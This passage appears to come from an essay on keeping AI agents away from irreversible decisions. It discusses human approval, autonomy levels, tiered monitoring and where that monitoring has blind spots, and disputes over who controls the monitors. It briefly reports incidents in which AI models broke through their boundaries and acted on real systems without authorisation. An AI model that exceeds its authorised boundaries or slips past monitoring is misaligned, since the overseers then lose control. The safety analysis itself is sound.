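Human approval is the remaining weakness. Shu and Wei warn that people who merely ratify a machine's proposals, under time pressure and with poor information, have not kept control. They suggest measuring how often people override AI in areas such as software operations. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a low override rate wouldn't show that reviewers were careless, so it would be better to plant some bad proposals and check whether reviewers reject them.

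Even without the proof, the boundaries are a sensible design rule, because they remove a dangerous power instead of trying to predict how an AI system would use it. Catastrophic decisions should also be rare enough for several people to spend hours on each, using separate sources of information. All such limits depend on the system keeping to them, which nobody can take for granted after the incidents of 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that in those incidents AI models broke through their boundaries and acted on real systems without specific authorisation.

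### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would set limits earlier, on the kinds of agent that people build. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed agent products and research and concluded that risks to people rise as users give up more control to an agent. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

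Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The case supports keeping a person between a warning and a launch, but it also shows that the person needs a second source of information and enough time to consult it.

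When the harm would be catastrophic, what an agent can cause matters more than whether it writes code, and this is the difficulty with Mitchell and colleagues' definition of full autonomy. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints, but their scale of autonomy drops the part about constraints and puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top. By that scale, an ordinary coding agent in a sealed test environment is fully autonomous. An agent that can only choose between two ready-made commands, one of which shuts down a grid, is not fully autonomous, even though it is much more dangerous.

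Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own goals without responsible human oversight. They argue that it would never become acceptable, because some of their objections would always apply. They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity's existence if it replaced its assigned goal with a harmful one. But they consider autonomous weapons an existential threat at a lower level of autonomy, where the system only adapts to changing conditions. A ban on agents that set their own goals would therefore not cover these weapons.

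Both papers accept agents with some human control, so neither answers how much control is enough. A system that needs only one hurried human approval before each irreversible act would pass most versions of their test.

### Continuous monitoring where the stakes are highest

If human approval is unreliable and nobody can list every danger, automated systems could monitor the most dangerous agents continuously. The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitoring that can halt an agent or call in a person. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether they are reversible, and what the agent can do.

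In response to the objection that limits would be better than monitoring, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that limits work only for failures somebody predicted, and that monitoring is for the others. The gap in Shu and Wei's list of irreversible decisions is a problem of the second kind.

Monitoring every agent equally would cost too much. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank that uses agents to check new customers' identities and credit histories. Recording every step would be impractical, and the records would be scattered among companies that don't share them. They recommend that the bank monitor its loan checks closely and its meeting summaries very little. They also cite Anthropic's system for detecting forbidden model outputs, which runs a light check on everything and a thorough check only on what the light one flags.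 This reduced the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

If monitoring gives a thorough check only to actions that a light check flags, a catastrophic action that the light check misses will never get the thorough one. A disaster may also build up from agents that each look unimportant, such as thousands of home energy assistants that all switch on heating at the same moment because they share a model. Somebody would have to watch the combined effect as well as the individual agents. Like any other interruption, an alarm must also come in time to prevent the harm, so monitoring helps a power grid only if the operators have slowed dangerous commands enough to leave time to respond.

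### Who controls the monitors

Extending such monitoring from one bank to a whole society raises a political objection. The underlying problem, according to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that any means of preventing humanity's destruction requires some person or group to have the power to prevent it.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that "no one entity should be in charge", not even a well-behaved AI. Barak accepts that the risks are real and favours safeguards, but thinks that a search for perfect safety would fail and also take away people's liberty. He thinks the American government faced real spies in the McCarthy period and real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked for the National Security Agency, but that these threats did not justify the loss of freedom.

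Kapoor and Narayanan make a more practical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They expect attempts to keep dangerous AI in a few hands to escalate. Freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only months, so a government that wanted to maintain the restriction would have to require licences for new models and then control what researchers publish. The defence would also depend on one chokepoint, and could fail if someone found a cheaper way to train models. They prefer resilience, which means spreading defences across society, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws.

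*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defends central control, proposing to locate AI chips, monitor large training runs and track researchers. It concedes that a government could abuse these powers, but argues that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever first controlled a superintelligent system could gain far more power than any monitoring agency would have.

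Which side is right depends largely on whether a disaster would leave anything to recover. Resilience works well against cyberattacks and blackouts, because undamaged parts of society can repair the rest. It helps much less with an irreversible collapse, except where it makes the collapse less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is above zero, whereas the proposed agreement is based on the belief that it is high. They acknowledge that more evidence may not settle the disagreement soon.

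The objection is weaker against monitoring within a single organisation, because a grid company that watches its own agent gains no new power over citizens. But if most companies buy their monitoring from the same two or three AI developers, those developers would be able to observe much of the economy and could stop a good deal of it. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for agents' records, with privacy rules built in from the start. If the format let companies change monitoring suppliers easily, it could also make them less dependent on any one developer.

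### What refusal costs

Keeping AI away from irreversible decisions can itself do irreversible harm. Sunstein makes the general point that sometimes every option involves a permanent loss, and a precaution against one such loss can cause another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine, so delay also leads to deaths. A simplified calculation shows why this can justify enormous risks. If a person has 40 years left and would have 400 after a successful outcome, accepting the gamble raises their expected lifespan as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 90%.

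That result depends on the size of the hoped-for gain and on counting only people who already exist, a restriction Bostrom adopts openly. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will find the gamble much worse, since extinction would prevent them from ever living. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who is 58 according to *Full Speed Ahead* and so might benefit from acceleration, calls the case for it "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

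Bostrom's argument is also about whether and when to build superintelligence, not what authority to give it. An AI system could help find a cure while people decide whether to release the cure. The analogy with surgery supports giving AI the authority to take irreversible actions only where the benefit depends on that authority.

Such cases exist, mostly where events move faster than people can. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* favours more autonomy when the time for a decision is shorter than a competent review, or when delay helps an attacker. If malicious software is spreading through a grid's control room, an agent that waits for approval may be too late to save the grid. The paper also lists reversibility among its reasons for autonomy, and disconnecting an infected computer from the network is easy to reverse. The grid company could let its agent do that immediately, while leaving any decision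 to shut down the region's electricity to its engineers. Decisions in missile defence can't be divided this way, because firing an interceptor and holding fire can both be irreversible.
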